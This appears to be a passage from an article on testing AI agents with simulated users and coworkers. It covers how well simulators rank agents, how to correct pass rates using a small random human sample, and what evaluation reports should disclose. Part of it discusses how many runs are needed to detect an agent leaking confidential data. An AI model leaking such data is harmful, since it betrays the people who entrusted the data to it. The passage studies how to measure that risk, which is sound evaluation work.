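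A different simulator does best at each level. One reason may be that a simulated user can rank agents well by judging them consistently, even if it doesn't resemble any particular person. Still, SimulatorArena's method put about six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, and Sonnet 5 about ten. A developer choosing between agents would therefore prefer SimulatorArena's method. A developer studying how an agent copes with a stubborn client would look at results on the individual level, because the simulated client has to stay stubborn.

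The comparison isn't entirely even. MIMESIS received only a goal and the agent's text, which is less than the simulators with a full profile had. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model from the same family as Sonnet 5, judged the users' reactions, and model judges can favour related models. Each session had only one user, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the simulators would portray colleagues who have bosses, rivals or grudges.

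### Correcting a score with a few real people

A developer who can't afford to repeat a whole test with people can repeat part of it, and use the difference to correct the rest. Suppose an agent passes 70% of 400 simulated tasks. The developer picks 60 of them at random and has people play the simulated roles. On those 60 tasks, the agent passes 62% with people and 71% with the simulator. The figures are invented, but the calculation is general:

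Corrected pass rate = 70% + (62% − 71%) = 61%

For each of the 60 tasks, the result with a person minus the result with the simulator is 1, 0 or −1. If the standard deviation of these differences is 0.6, the standard error of the correction is 0.6 / √60, or about 7.7 percentage points. The 95% range around 61% then runs from roughly 46% to 76%. That range includes the original 70%, so 60 tasks would not be enough to show that the simulator was wrong. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 900 tasks with people, more than the test contains.

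Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. It uses a few real measurements to estimate the average error in many predictions, then corrects for it. The correction is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the sample is random. If the developer repeated only the tasks that had looked suspicious, the correction would not apply to the rest.

Poor predictions make the result less precise, however. In this example, the 60 human results alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of about 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the corrected figure. A standard deviation of 0.6 implies that passing with the simulator and passing with a person correlate at only about 0.2. That correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.5 for the plain correction to be more precise than the human results alone. Refined versions of the method avoid the loss by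 giving weak predictions less weight. They would put the estimate at about 61.8% with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the 400 simulated runs would have added almost no precision.

A correlation that low is realistic. When Kantharuban and Mueller compared τ-bench results task by task, plain simulators predicted how agents would do with real people only slightly better than guessing. Running each simulated task several times and averaging the results would help and would cost little.

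How well simulated people stand in for real ones also depends on what the developer wants to predict. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulated twin of each person do the same. The twins matched the people well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Simulated twins might therefore help estimate how many people buy, but would hardly help predict which products they choose. The F1 score also needs a baseline for comparison, because if 82% of the people had bought something, twins that always bought would have scored 0.9 too.

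Measuring rare misconduct requires far larger samples. If an agent leaks confidential data in 1% of runs with real people, there is a 55% chance that 60 such runs will contain no leak. Finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 5%. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 runs, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a single leak.

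The correction can even produce a negative rate. Suppose the agent leaks in four of the 400 simulated runs, including one of the 60 that people repeat, and never leaks with people. The corrected rate is then 1.0% + (0% − 1.7%), or −0.7%.

A developer can use human testers more efficiently by having them repeat a larger share of the tasks that looked dangerous in simulation, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This works if simulated people at least provoke misconduct in the same tasks as real people. It does little to help find leaks that happen only because a real colleague is more persuasive than any simulated one.

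### What a test report should state

The report should name the exact simulator model and its settings. Jain and Sandhu disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the simulated customers without extended reasoning because their software failed to pass on the setting. Without this detail, a reader might blame the model alone for its many role violations in telecom. The report should also include the prompts, since they determine how much a simulated colleague volunteers and how soon she gives in. Publishing every scenario would let future models learn the test, but a developer can publish the shared instructions with a few sample personas and show the rest to outside reviewers.

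A test should report at least the share of runs with any role violation and the share with a violation that could have changed the result. CoworkerBench publishes only the second. A test should also report how many runs were voided and why. If language models do the checking, more than one should be used, because Hathidara and colleagues found that changing the judge shifted simulators' realism scores and sometimes their order. They also had judges compare human messages with other human messages, and simulated messages with other simulated ones, which shows what scores a judge gives when there is no real difference to find.

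The developer should then repeat the test with a simulator from a second model family, because a simulator from the same family may share the first one's habits. The developer also needs to rerun the test with the original simulator so that readers can distinguish the effect of the new model from chance. The report should include results for each task as well as totals, because the totals can stay the same while different tasks fail. The second simulator can be inexpensive. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, Gemma 31B cost less than a third as much per conversation as Gemini 3.5 Flash and stayed in role almost as often.

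For any comparison with people, the report should give the number of participants, who they were, how the developer chose their tasks, and the margin of error. It should also specify whether participants took the place of the agent, as in CoworkerBench, or of the simulated people. If nobody has replaced the simulated people with real ones, the report should state this beside the main score: "The agent passed 70% of tasks with simulated coworkers. We have not measured its pass rate with people."
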